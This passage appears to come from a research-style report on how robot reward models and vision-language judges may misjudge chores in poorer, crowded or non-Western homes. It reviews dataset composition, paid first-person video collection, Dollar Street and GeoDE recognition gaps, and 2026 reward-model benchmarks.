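An unfamiliar layout isn't always harder to see. Take a camera at height c, a pot with its rim at height r, and a horizontal distance d from the camera to the near edge of the rim. If the pot is w wide, the camera can see down the far wall to a depth of

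$$s=w\,\frac{c-r}{d}$$

Suppose the camera is 1.2 m up and half a metre away, and the pot is 24 cm wide and 15 cm deep. On a worktop hob, with the rim at 1.0 m, the camera sees about 10 cm down the far wall and misses the bottom. On a floor stove, with the rim at 0.3 m, its line of sight would reach 43 cm down, far more than the pot's depth, so the bottom is in plain view. The reward model therefore has a clearer view of the rice on the floor stove, but it probably lacks training videos that show cooked rice from that angle.

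In EPIC-KITCHENS, "open" and "close" often occur with cupboards, drawers and fridges. When participants narrated their own videos afterwards, they mentioned opening more often than closing, which Damen and colleagues attribute to attention having moved on to the next goal. A closed door is a useful sign that a fitted kitchen is tidy, so even there, labels are sparse for the moment that matters most when a reward model judges tidiness. Open shelves don't provide this sign because they have no doors to close.

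Crowding can also cause false failures, because judges such as RoboJev assess the end of the clip. If the robot puts a plate on the shelf and a child takes it for dinner before the recording stops, the last frame shows an unfinished job, and the judge may record a failure.

### Homes built in a computer

Simulation may not avoid these problems. Developers can build any simulated home at little cost, but in practice they mostly copy existing buildings or floor plans. Some simulated homes are scans, such as the 1,000 buildings in Habitat-Matterport 3D (2021), which were captured with a type of camera that estate agents use for online viewings. Others are partly or wholly generated, so it matters whose floor plans the generator started from.

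*RoboHome* (2026) started from 80,788 plans in RPLAN, a collection of apartment plans from the Asian property market, kept 44,036 as valid, and produced more than 20,000 furnished homes. The plans aren't Western, which distinguishes them from the web pictures. But they come from formal housing, so the collection is unlikely to contain many single-room homes or yards with a stove.

The clean-up may narrow the range further. The developers discard scenes in which objects overlap or float, or something blocks a door. The door rule is sensible because a robot can't practise in a room it can't enter. But in crowded homes a bed or a stack of boxes often blocks a door, and the check removes these realistic layouts along with software errors. Similarly, a quality rule used to filter web pictures also changed whose pictures were kept.

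A newer approach generates the home from a description of the people in it. *Realistic Synthetic Household Data Generation at Scale* (2026) uses language models to create both the rooms and the household's behaviour, and to adjust each to fit the other. A developer could ask for a household of six who share one room and cook outside, but the result would depend on how the model represents such a home.

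Image generators produce too little variety, which is some reason to worry that generated homes will have the same problem. *GeoDiv* (2026) reports that across the generators it examined, cooking pots nearly always had more than one handle. For most generators, the ground in pictures of Nigeria was only dirt or gravel, and in pictures of the United States only grass. A developer who used such a model to make up for missing data on African homes would get more pictures labelled "Nigeria" but very little of Nigeria's variety. These findings are about pictures, not three-dimensional rooms, so they don't show how varied generated homes are.

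### Paying people to film their chores

In 2026, companies began paying for far more first-person video than the older collections contain. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film*, reports on men and women across India who record their housework for robot developers. An AFP story in Dawn (2026) describes one of them, a 25-year-old in Chennai who earns 250 rupees (a little over two dollars) an hour slicing mangoes with a smartphone strapped to her head.

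China's plans are larger. Rest of World reports that the retailer JD.com is working with the city of Suqian to produce 10 million hours of training data in two years, and eventually wants to include 100,000 employees and 500,000 other workers. Residents of a "data collection neighborhood" film themselves doing chores, and other people record in a care centre and on a kiwifruit farm. In Beijing, a customer paid 149 yuan for a three-hour visit by a housekeeper and a robot, whose main job was to collect data from his flat.

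The Denver Gazette reports that the company Micro1 pays people in Brazil, Argentina, India and the United States to wear recording glasses. It also reports that the robot maker Figure AI plans to work with the property company Brookfield to capture footage in 100,000 homes. Reka, an AI company, has released more than 10,000 hours of video that paid collectors filmed in their daily lives.

This material should correct much of the geographic skew. The web collections lack kitchens like those in Chennai, and these videos show them in use, with water in the basin and someone else's shopping on the floor. It is much less certain that the videos correct the skew by income and layout, for several reasons.

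Some of the homes in the videos are staged. The Indian firm Objectways runs a studio where workers do chores in fake, fully furnished apartment rooms (Business Report, 2026). *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) reports that the studio changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming. In an audit by country, thousands of hours filmed in one studio flat would count as Indian household data. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots How to Do* (Hu, 2026) notes that some of the new robot-training jobs in China are at company facilities. China Daily (2026) reports plans for a training ground in Fujian of more than 3,000 square metres, with household, industrial and commercial settings, where robots would work around the clock.

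Paying people to film their chores also changes real homes. Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong province, films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan (about $3) an hour, and told Rest of World that her flat is now spotless from the daily cleaning. A video of someone cleaning a spotless flat starts and ends with nearly the same picture, so a reward model can learn little from it about what cleaning changes.

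The totals also don't show how many people took part. If all 600,000 people in JD.com's plan contributed equally, 10 million hours would come to about 17 hours each. If everyone recorded as much as Gao, every day for two years, about 2,300 people would be enough. Recordings from 600,000 people would cover far more homes and workplaces than recordings from 2,300, which could all come from a few housing estates. Figure AI's plan has a related weakness, since homes reached through one large property company may have similar fittings.

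Buyers of the data often can't check any of this. Reka lists the origin of its raw recordings as "multiple regions". Even with full documentation, buyers wouldn't know how much first-person video helps a robot. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the approach is "just very unproven". He was talking about robots that act, but the doubt applies to reward models as well. Video of hands may teach a reward model what put-away dishes look like in a Chennai kitchen, but it can't show how a gripper tends to drop them.

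### A narrow range of commands

A reward model compares the video with an instruction, so the audit has to cover the instructions too. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) counted the instructions in four datasets from Open X-Embodiment and in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Fewer than 2% of the instructions in each had unique wording, compared with 80% in ALFRED, a household dataset whose makers put more emphasis on language.

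| Dataset | Different instructions | Share of all instructions | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| LIBERO | 112 | 1.7% | 79 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.8% | 928 |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |

Much of the repetition comes from robots attempting the same command many times, which is useful because training a judge requires many good and bad attempts at the same task. The small vocabularies are more worrying. The 49 words in RT-1, a widely used set of kitchen recordings, include Coke, Pepsi, 7up, Red Bull and RXBAR (an American snack bar), but none of the words in "put the clean dishes away". A judge built on a VLM has learned those words in its earlier training, but it can't learn from recordings like these which final scenes satisfy the command.

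Only four words occurred in all the datasets that Wanna and colleagues compared: "move", "close", "open" and "pick". "Open" and "close" apply to doors, drawers and lids, so they suit a fitted kitchen better than one with open shelves. Negations and conditions appeared in fewer than 2% of instructions. People use them all the time at home, as in "put the dishes away, but not on the shelf by the stove", and probably need more of these exceptions in a home with little storage.

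Wanna and colleagues suggest using language models to paraphrase existing commands. That would help with synonyms but wouldn't add new ideas of what counts as finished, because each paraphrase is paired with the same video as the original command. RoboReward's altered instructions have the same limit, since a model can generate a request for a pepper on a shelf only if that request makes sense in the scene. Wanna and colleagues also say they measured repetitiveness, not cultural bias, so their figures can't show whose way of speaking is missing.

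### An audit sheet

Machine-learning researchers have a standard form for describing a dataset, the datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which documents 10,124 hours of skilled manual work, follows their questions on topics such as purpose, makers and funding. A deployer of home robots can use the same form and add questions about the homes. Eleven such fields follow for the original EPIC-KITCHENS release, which Damen and colleagues documented well enough to fill in most of them.

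| Field | EPIC-KITCHENS (2018) | What it means for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Bristol 15, Toronto 8, Catania 8, Seattle 1 | No home in Africa, Asia or South America |
| Homes and hours | 32 kitchens, 55 hours, at most 4.6 hours from one person | No single home dominates |
| Household income | Not reported | Error rates by income are impossible |
| Layout | Not labelled, and the recording rules assume a separate kitchen | One-room homes are probably absent |
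| People present | One | No practice with interruptions or crowding |
| Light | Time of day reported, brightness not | Dim rooms need a separate check |
| Who recorded, and why | Unpaid volunteers of 10 nationalities | Little reason to stage chores, but a self-selected group |
| Changes to the home | Participants removed portraits, mirrors and other identifying items | Slightly barer rooms than in daily life |
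| Language of the labels | English 17, Italian 7, Spanish 6, Greek 1, Chinese 1; crowd workers translated | Local names for objects may be lost |
| Success and failure | Actions and an overall goal, no verdict on the result | Can't train or test a judge without new labels |
| Homes kept for testing | Yes, a test set of unseen kitchens | Tests new kitchens, though of a similar kind |

Suppliers can still label the layout of homes they have already filmed, because the footage shows whether the storage has doors, whether people cook at floor level and how many people share the room. They have to ask about income at the time of recording, because it isn't visible and nobody can recover it reliably later. A broad income band and a random home number would be enough, without a name or an address.

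Developers already keep records of this kind for other purposes. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a dataset of more than 20,000 hours from over 480 scenes, measures its mix of tasks, scenes and objects and uses the figures to set the proportions of each training set. The public release of *AIRoA MoMa* records the site and robot for every episode, so a tester can hold out a whole site for testing. If each episode had a home number instead of a site, a deployer could hold out whole homes in the same way.

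## How much worse models recognise things in poorer and non-Western homes

An audit can show that a model's training data contains few one-room homes or outdoor kitchens, but not how much this affects the model's performance. Researchers have mostly measured the effect by asking models to identify household objects or rooms in still photographs, then comparing the answers across incomes or regions. On the best-known test, models do much worse on photographs from poor homes than on those from rich homes, though some of the gap reflects how people took and labelled the photographs. None of these studies tested a robot reward model, so any conclusion about how well such models judge tasks is an inference from how well other models recognise objects and rooms.

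### Early results on Dollar Street

Most of the studies use Dollar Street, a set of photographs taken for Gapminder, a Swedish foundation. The photographers spent up to a day in each of 404 homes and took pictures of as many as 289 items, such as toothbrushes, stoves and beds (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, *The Dollar Street Dataset*, 2022). The monthly "income" attached to each picture is an estimate of what each adult in the home consumes, including food the family grows, adjusted for local prices. It ranges from $27 to $19,671.

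*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on an earlier release with 264 homes: cloud services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and one network trained on public data. Each system made five guesses per picture, and people checked whether any matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems guessed food when shown soap from a Nepalese home, with guesses including cheese, bread and a burger.

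DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to objects that look different from one home to another and to familiar objects in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. The systems date from February 2019, so the exact figures are no longer current, but every later type of model described here shows the same pattern.

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested seven networks trained on ImageNet, again allowing five guesses. Average accuracy was 18.0% on the quarter of pictures from the poorest homes and 57.4% on the quarter from the richest. They then trained one of the networks further (fine-tuned it) on roughly 13,000 Dollar Street pictures, none of them from homes in the test set. Its accuracy averaged 75% and was about the same at every income level.

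This encouraging result suggests that pictures from poor homes aren't inherently harder to recognise, and that a fairly modest number of examples can make up for their absence from the original training data. But the fine-tuned network learned both what objects look like in these homes and how Dollar Street uses its labels. For example, Dollar Street may label a picture of a hand "toothbrush" if people in that home clean their teeth with their fingers, and a network can learn this convention without getting any better at recognising what is in the picture.

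### CLIP and the poorest quarter

The ImageNet networks choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas CLIP compares a picture with a sentence. The simplest reward models use that comparison directly, so CLIP's results are more relevant to robots. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each Dollar Street picture and a sentence naming its label, such as "This is a photo of a toilet".

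They also ran a retrieval test. If Dollar Street has N pictures of toilet paper, the test takes the N pictures with the highest similarity to "toilet paper" and counts how many of them actually show it. The table shows both results beside the accuracy of the seven ImageNet networks. The income bands differ by a few dollars between the two studies.

| Monthly income (dollars) | ImageNet networks, accuracy with five guesses | CLIP, average similarity to the right label | CLIP, toilet-paper pictures found |
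|---|---|---|---|
| 27–200 | 18.0% | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| 200–685 | 34.1% | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| 685–2,000 | 44.7% | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| Over 2,000 | 57.4% | 0.256 | 86.5% |

CLIP's average similarity hardly differs between the two richer groups, and most of the drop is in the poorest group. Two larger encoders showed the same pattern. A difference of 0.023 can matter because similarities for correct labels all fall within a narrow range. In the very poorest homes, about 75% of the pictures scored below 0.25. If a developer set a success threshold of 0.25 based on richer homes, a CLIP-based judge could plausibly reject many finished tasks in the poorest ones, though nobody in these studies tested this.

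The retrieval figures exaggerate the problem for a robot that only compares pictures taken in one home. The test ranks pictures from rich and poor homes together and keeps only the top N, so slightly lower scores can exclude nearly all the pictures from poor homes. Over all labels, it missed 86.5% of the pictures from the poorest quarter.

CLIP also sometimes scores well for the wrong reason. Nwatu and colleagues found that pictures labelled "get water" could score highly just because they showed a lake or a puddle. They also searched for pairs of labels whose pictures CLIP represents similarly across countries. Washing clothes in poor Nigerian homes was close to doing dishes in rich Nepalese ones, and beds in poor Malawian homes were close to walls in rich French ones. A reward model that confuses laundry with washing-up could reward a household robot for the wrong chore.

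### Recognising the room

Naming a room depends more on the whole scene than on any one object. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested how well six older image networks and GPT-4V named the rooms in about 1,200 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. GPT-4V was a leading VLM from OpenAI at the time and has long been superseded. The study grouped countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

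They repeated the test on pictures from Airbnb, a home rental website. The table gives GPT-4V's results in percent. Answers like "room" or "dwelling" count as vague.

| Pictures | Low development | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, correct room | 43 | 56 | 79 | 91 |
| Dollar Street, vague answer | 37 | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Airbnb in 12 countries, correct room | 79 | 80 | 81 | 82 |

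On Dollar Street, the gap between the least and most developed countries is 48 points. Some of this gap may reflect caution. Greene and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V gave vague answers when it was uncertain, or because its developers had trained it to avoid insulting labels. The older networks' five guesses included an insulting label, such as "slum" or "jail cell", for 27% of the pictures. A success detector has to answer yes or no, and it isn't clear which answer a model this uncertain about the room would give.

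Once Greene and colleagues accounted for family income, a country's level of development no longer significantly predicted GPT-4V's results on Dollar Street. This supports asking suppliers for the income of the homes in their data as well as the country.

They also found a gap within the United States. On about 1,000 Airbnb pictures, GPT-4V named the room correctly 80% of the time in lower-income counties and 91% in higher-income ones. Web datasets contain more pictures from the United States than from almost anywhere else, so a shortage of American pictures can't explain this gap. However, county income is only a rough guide to how wealthy any one home is, and an Airbnb listing isn't a typical home.

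Greene and colleagues also measured how closely CLIP associates pictures of homes with 20 positive and 20 negative words. CLIP associated pictures from poorer homes more closely with the negative words. If a developer writes a goal such as "a clean, pleasant kitchen", CLIP's reward might therefore start lower in a poor home, whatever the robot does. This effect on rewards is a guess, and the association is fairly weak, since income and development explain only about 16% of the variation.

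### What the misrecognised pictures have in common

These studies show a gap but don't show which features of the pictures cause it. In 2023, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues investigated the causes in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. For each kind of object, they chose as typical the three Dollar Street pictures that a standard network recognised correctly with the most confidence. Annotators then compared about 14,000 other pictures with these and ticked whichever of sixteen factors, such as colour, shape, background or texture, set each picture apart.

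For each factor X, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

$$\frac{P(X\mid\text{error})-P(X)}{P(X)}$$

If annotators ticked "texture" for 5% of all pictures and for 10% of the ones a model got wrong, the ratio is 1, meaning that texture is twice as common among the mistakes as overall. A ratio of 0 means a factor is equally common in both.

For CLIP, the highest ratios were 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion (something blocks part of the object) and 0.73 for objects that look unusually small. In low-income homes, mistakes were most associated with texture, occlusion and darker lighting, and the ratio for texture reached 1.7. In high-income homes, mistakes were most associated with objects that look small. Networks with quite different designs had similar weaknesses.

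Low light and blocked views both appear in real photographs from poor homes. This evidence is useful because their effects on a robot's camera are otherwise largely inferred from geometry or guessed. Both problems may be worse for a robot, since a photographer can open a curtain or step to one side, while a robot's own arm is often in front of the object.

The method is partly circular. The typical pictures are ones that a network already recognises easily, so we would expect models to do worse on pictures that differ from them. The useful finding is which differences go with the mistakes. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis shows associations, not causes. For example, a dark picture from a poor home may also show an unfamiliar kind of stove, and the error ratio can't separate the effect of the lighting from that of the stove.

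A simple bound also shows that texture can't account for most of the gap. CLIP's top-five accuracy was about 93% in high-income homes and 62% in low-income ones, according to the paper's opening illustration (the text gives a drop of 25.7 points). Annotators marked texture as a factor in 10.2% of the low-income pictures and 2.0% of the high-income ones. Even if CLIP got all of those low-income pictures wrong, they would make up about 10 of its 38 points of error in low-income homes. The real share could be a little higher, because annotators marked only the factors they thought most distinctive.

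### Training one cause away

A better way to test a cause is to remove a model's sensitivity to it and see whether the gap shrinks. Image networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape, so they tend to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this reliance by repainting the training pictures in the styles of random paintings. Texture then no longer indicates what the object is, so the network has to learn its shape.

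Gustafson and colleagues used ImageNet to train both a network of this kind and an ordinary one of the same design, then compared them. The full figures are in another version of their paper, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023). These are accuracies in percent, with five guesses allowed per image.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Less reliance on texture |
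|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Marked for texture, low income | 25.2 | 29.3 |
| Marked for texture, Africa | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Marked for texture, Asia | 24.4 | 25.0 |

The gain was largest in low-income pictures with unusual texture, as the researchers expected, which makes it more likely that texture causes some of the mistakes. The evidence is weak, though. By the paper's counts, at most about 390 low-income pictures could have been marked as having unusual texture, so a gain of 4.1 points means at most about 16 more pictures named correctly. That is about 0.4 points across all low-income pictures.

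By contrast, the fine-tuned network of Gaviria Rojas and colleagues did equally well at all incomes after training on pictures from the homes themselves. The two experiments used different networks and label sets, so the sizes of their effects aren't strictly comparable. Still, training on relevant examples closed nearly all of the gap, while removing one weakness closed only a little of it. Gustafson and colleagues report only an association for darkness and occlusion.

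### Whether the labels are at fault

The gap may come from odd labels rather than poor recognition. If a family sleeps on a straw mat and the dataset labels the picture "bed", a model that answers "mat" is marked wrong for a sensible answer. DeVries and colleagues noticed this problem early on, pointing out that pictures labelled "refrigerators" from poorer homes may show pots and pans that people use to keep things cool.

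When Gustafson and colleagues checked the labels, their first annotators, who were all from Indonesia, disagreed with the label on 18.1% of the pictures. The researchers then sent those pictures to 79 people in six countries. People from the same region as the picture rejected the label 49.1% of the time, against 46.8% for people from elsewhere. This suggests the disagreement didn't arise because the labels made sense only locally, since local people should then have accepted them more often.

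Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in how people understand the labels aren't an important source of variation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. Even among people from the same region, about half of the second opinions also disagreed with the labels. As a rough estimate, many people in any region would dispute 9% of the labels.

How much of the gap the disputed labels could explain depends on which homes they come from. Low-income pictures make up less than a fifth of the dataset, by the counts in *Pinpointing Why*. If all the disputed labels, 9% of the total, were on those pictures, they would affect about half of them, which would be enough to produce the whole gap. This is unlikely, but the overall rate can't rule it out.

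The objects involved suggest that at least some of the labelling problem is concentrated in poor homes. Among the disputed pictures, people rejected the label most often for toilet paper (88.4%), refrigerators (83.5%) and toothbrushes (79.3%), and much less often for cooking pots (19.8%). Poor households often use substitutes for the first three. Nwatu and colleagues found grass, leaves, newspaper and water among the pictures of "toilet paper". So the drop in CLIP's retrieval of toilet paper from 86.5% to 7.3%, one of the most striking results in this literature, is probably some of the weakest evidence about how well CLIP recognises objects.

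After fine-tuning, accuracy in poor homes reached about the same level as in rich homes. This is some evidence against the labels in poor homes being simply wrong at random, since no network could have learned to predict random labels. The labels seem to follow rules that a network can learn, even where those rules aren't the ones an English-speaking web user would expect.

Some of these odd labels are correct for a home robot's purposes. A person who says "make the bed" in a home with a straw mat means the mat, and a reward model that looks for a mattress will misjudge whether the robot has done the task. The labelling objection therefore weakens the claim that models can't see objects in poor homes, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work there. To address the mismatch, *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels Dollar Street by what each object is for.

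### Whether the photographs are at fault

Low resolution doesn't explain why models do worse on pictures from poor homes. According to Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, African pictures average 11.5 megapixels and European ones 11.1, and Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between resolution and accuracy (below 0.05). Other aspects of picture quality may still matter, since darker lighting was associated with mistakes in low-income homes.

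The Airbnb results give this objection some support. Hosts take those pictures to attract guests, so they usually tidy up and turn on the lights, and GPT-4V's accuracy on these pictures varied by only 3 points between the least and most developed countries. But a home rented to travellers is also likely to be richer than its neighbours. Better photographs and richer homes would both shrink the gap, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. In either case, a home robot's camera will record rooms that nobody has prepared for a photograph.

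For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object. The instructions required good light, no blur and an unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the picture. Staff then checked every image. These rules remove most of the factors that Gustafson and colleagues linked to mistakes, apart from texture. Asking for named objects also avoided much of the trouble with labels.

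CLIP's accuracy still varied by region. It correctly named 85.8% of the objects in Europe, 84.4% in the Americas, 84.0% in West Asia, 81.9% in South-East Asia, 79.9% in East Asia and 78.7% in Africa. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy varied more between regions than chance would explain, and for 21 of them this held under a much stricter test. Results for household objects were among the worst. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and only 37.3% of dustbins overall.

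Better pictures and clearer labels don't eliminate the difference, but the 7-point gap between Europe and Africa is far smaller than the gap between rich and poor homes in Dollar Street. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a model on random English pairs and tested it on both Dollar Street and GeoDE, which allows a fairer comparison. Its error rates in the poorest and richest Dollar Street homes differed by about 33 points, while its error rates for Africa and Europe on GeoDE differed by less than 3.

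GeoDE isn't enough evidence to attribute all of the other 30 points to bad labels and poor photographs, because it compares regions and doesn't record income. Its contributors took pictures with a phone app, and most of those in Africa lived in Egypt, Nigeria or South Africa, so the poorest homes are probably rare in it. The instructions may also have excluded some of the things in those homes. Contributors at first sent too few photos of stoves, and Ramaswamy and colleagues fixed this by defining a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which, taken literally, excludes wood and charcoal stoves.

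Another of their experiments suggests that GeoDE's clean pictures leave out a lot. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 13 kinds of object. On Dollar Street, it took 3,000 GeoDE training pictures to match the accuracy that 250 Dollar Street pictures gave. When the classifiers were tested on GeoDE instead, training on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures couldn't match training on 250 GeoDE pictures. The two datasets look different, so a good score on one is limited evidence of how well a model will do on the other, or on images from a robot's camera.

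### Where things stand in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since 2019, but the most recent result on Dollar Street suggests that whether the gap has closed depends on how it is measured. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) proposes a score that predicts how well an image classifier will handle unfamiliar pictures. The score is based on whether the classifier's outputs are more alike for two pictures of the same kind of thing than for two unrelated pictures. Across 27 classifiers trained on ImageNet, higher scores went with higher accuracy on Dollar Street (rank correlation 0.94).

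Models with higher scores also had a larger percentage-point gap between high-income and low-income homes (a correlation of 0.75), but the gap as a proportion of accuracy showed no significant trend. For example, a hypothetical weak classifier might get 40% right in richer homes and 30% in poorer ones, while a strong one gets 80% and 60%. The strong classifier is more accurate in both groups. Its gap is twice as large, at 20 points instead of 10, but its accuracy in poorer homes is still three-quarters of its accuracy in richer ones.

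Mahbub and Biswas conclude that current designs improve recognition for all income groups without closing the gap between them. However, the relative gap may be narrowing slowly. Its correlation with the score was −0.38, which is very close to the usual significance threshold for a sample of only 27 classifiers. Their test also used only 1,600 pictures, a small part of Dollar Street.

A gap measured in percentage points can't keep growing indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On GeoDE, CLIP's error rate was 21.3% for Africa and 14.2% for Europe, while the 2025 model's rates were 7.9% and 5.2%. The gap fell from 7.1 points to 2.7, but both models made about one and a half times as many errors for Africa as for Europe.

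The classifiers in *STAMP* aren't VLMs, and the leading VLMs of 2026 are far more capable than any model in these studies. A search of 2026 preprints found no scores for them on Dollar Street or GeoDE, though some may exist elsewhere. They score very high on simple questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of which included an image. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% on the subset they answered.

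Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether models are right every time. They arranged the questions in families of four close variants and asked each question six times. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

They multiplied this chance across the four questions in a family. On this strict measure, a model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores only one third, because one question has c = 5. The five best models scored 85.8% on average.

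The models get 16 answers in a row right less often than they get a single answer right, but more often than they would if mistakes fell at random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. So the mistakes must cluster in particular families of questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

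For homes, the most important question is whether a model's errors cluster in particular households. A model with 97% average accuracy could be wrong about 3% of the pictures in every home, or about most of the pictures in a few homes. *Humanity's First Exam* sorts its questions by skill, such as counting objects or identifying colours, so its overall scores don't show which is closer to the truth for household scenes. The older results on Dollar Street make it reasonable to guess that errors are somewhat concentrated in poorer homes.

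The best current models would quite possibly do well on Dollar Street, and somebody should run the test, which would take an afternoon. Even a good result would have limited bearing on many robots, because their reward models often contain smaller components, such as RoboReward's frozen encoder. Wang and colleagues tested encoders of that general type in 2025 and still found a gap of about 30 points between the richest and poorest homes.

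## What current tests of robot reward models show and leave out

Several groups have tested reward models by comparing their judgments of recorded robot attempts with a person's or, in simulation, with the simulator's own record. In six tests from 2026, even good reward models made many mistakes, and the number varied widely between sets of recordings. None of the six shows how the mistakes are distributed across households.

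### Grading 2,831 attempts

Lee and colleagues gave 22 VLMs, including their own RoboReward models, the video and instruction for 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. Each model graded the final state from 1 to 5. A person had checked every reference grade, and the researchers dropped any attempt whose grade that person couldn't confirm. They then measured how far each model's grade $\hat r_i$ was from the reference grade $r_i$, on average:

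$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811, though both GPT models are now more than a year old.

An average error of 0.67 could mean that the model is one grade off in two of every three attempts, which would be acceptable for many uses. It could also mean that the model grades a complete failure as perfect in one of every six. The average also combines grades that are too high with grades that are too low, so it can't be used to calculate the rates of false success and false failure.

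The averages also conceal large differences between data sources. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on a dataset from Austin, Texas, and 1.366 on one from Tokyo. It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5 copes with Texas and struggles with Japan, but the two datasets also differ in robot, camera and task. Even if each of these simply adds its own amount to the error, the comparison gives only their sum:

$$1.366-0.283=\Delta_{\text{robot}}+\Delta_{\text{camera}}+\Delta_{\text{task}}+\Delta_{\text{place}}$$

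A single comparison can't separate the effects of four factors. Other results in the benchmark suggest that place is often not the main one. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one dataset from Berkeley, California (0.395), but its error on another dataset from Berkeley was 1.394. GPT-5's error on the first dataset was 1.174, so how hard a dataset is depends partly on the model.

A model's accuracy can vary widely with the task alone. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3 pairs of frames from eight tasks in one kitchen simulator and asked which frame was closer to success. The frames often differed only slightly, so this is harder than judging a finished chore. Gemini was right 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was lowest (39.8%) for moving things from the counter to the stove and highest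 (70.6%) for moving them from the counter to a cabinet.

### What RoboReward's benchmark holds back

A test shows how a reward model performs in unfamiliar homes only if some homes are left out of the training data. Lee and colleagues instead left out some task descriptions, so no instruction in the test appears in the training set. But a test attempt can be recorded at the same table, with the same robot and camera, as many training attempts. For their own models, the benchmark therefore estimates the error on a new instruction in a familiar place.

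The most useful part for a home robot is probably RoboArena, which supplies 1,000 of the attempts. Its failures occurred naturally in a broad range of scenes, while researchers constructed most failures in the other sources from successful videos. The three leading models all did worse on RoboArena than overall, with RoboReward scoring 0.768, GPT-5 mini 0.862 and GPT-5 1.028. But the overall score weights every data source about equally, so RoboArena makes up roughly a twentieth of it despite supplying a third of the attempts.

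Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller RoboReward model without the constructed failures. Its error on RoboArena barely changed (0.797, against 0.806 with the full training set), but its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Training on real failures from one robot platform evidently didn't enable it to recognise failures on others. The comparison overstates this a little, because the full training set contains failures constructed in the same way as those in the test.

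In the final test, a real robot arm practised two tasks in settings absent from RoboReward's training data. Its rewards came from a person, RoboReward or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The table gives the success rate in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
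| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was clearly useful in both settings, but how far it fell short of a person is less clear. The monkey task had 10 successes with RoboReward and 15 with a person, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

### Judges in unfamiliar laboratories

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues went further in testing new places, recording attempts for Robometer in six scenes that none of the models they compared had trained on. All six scenes are at American universities (the University of Southern California, MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas). The paper gives the total as 976 recordings, but its appendix lists 571, more than half of them from one type of arm at MIT.

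One test measured how well reward models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The score, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the better RoboReward model.

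Robometer also scored 0.94 on a more common measure, the correlation between a reward model's score and the time elapsed in a successful video. That figure is much weaker evidence because, as Liang, Lin and colleagues point out, a score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1 without using the video at all.

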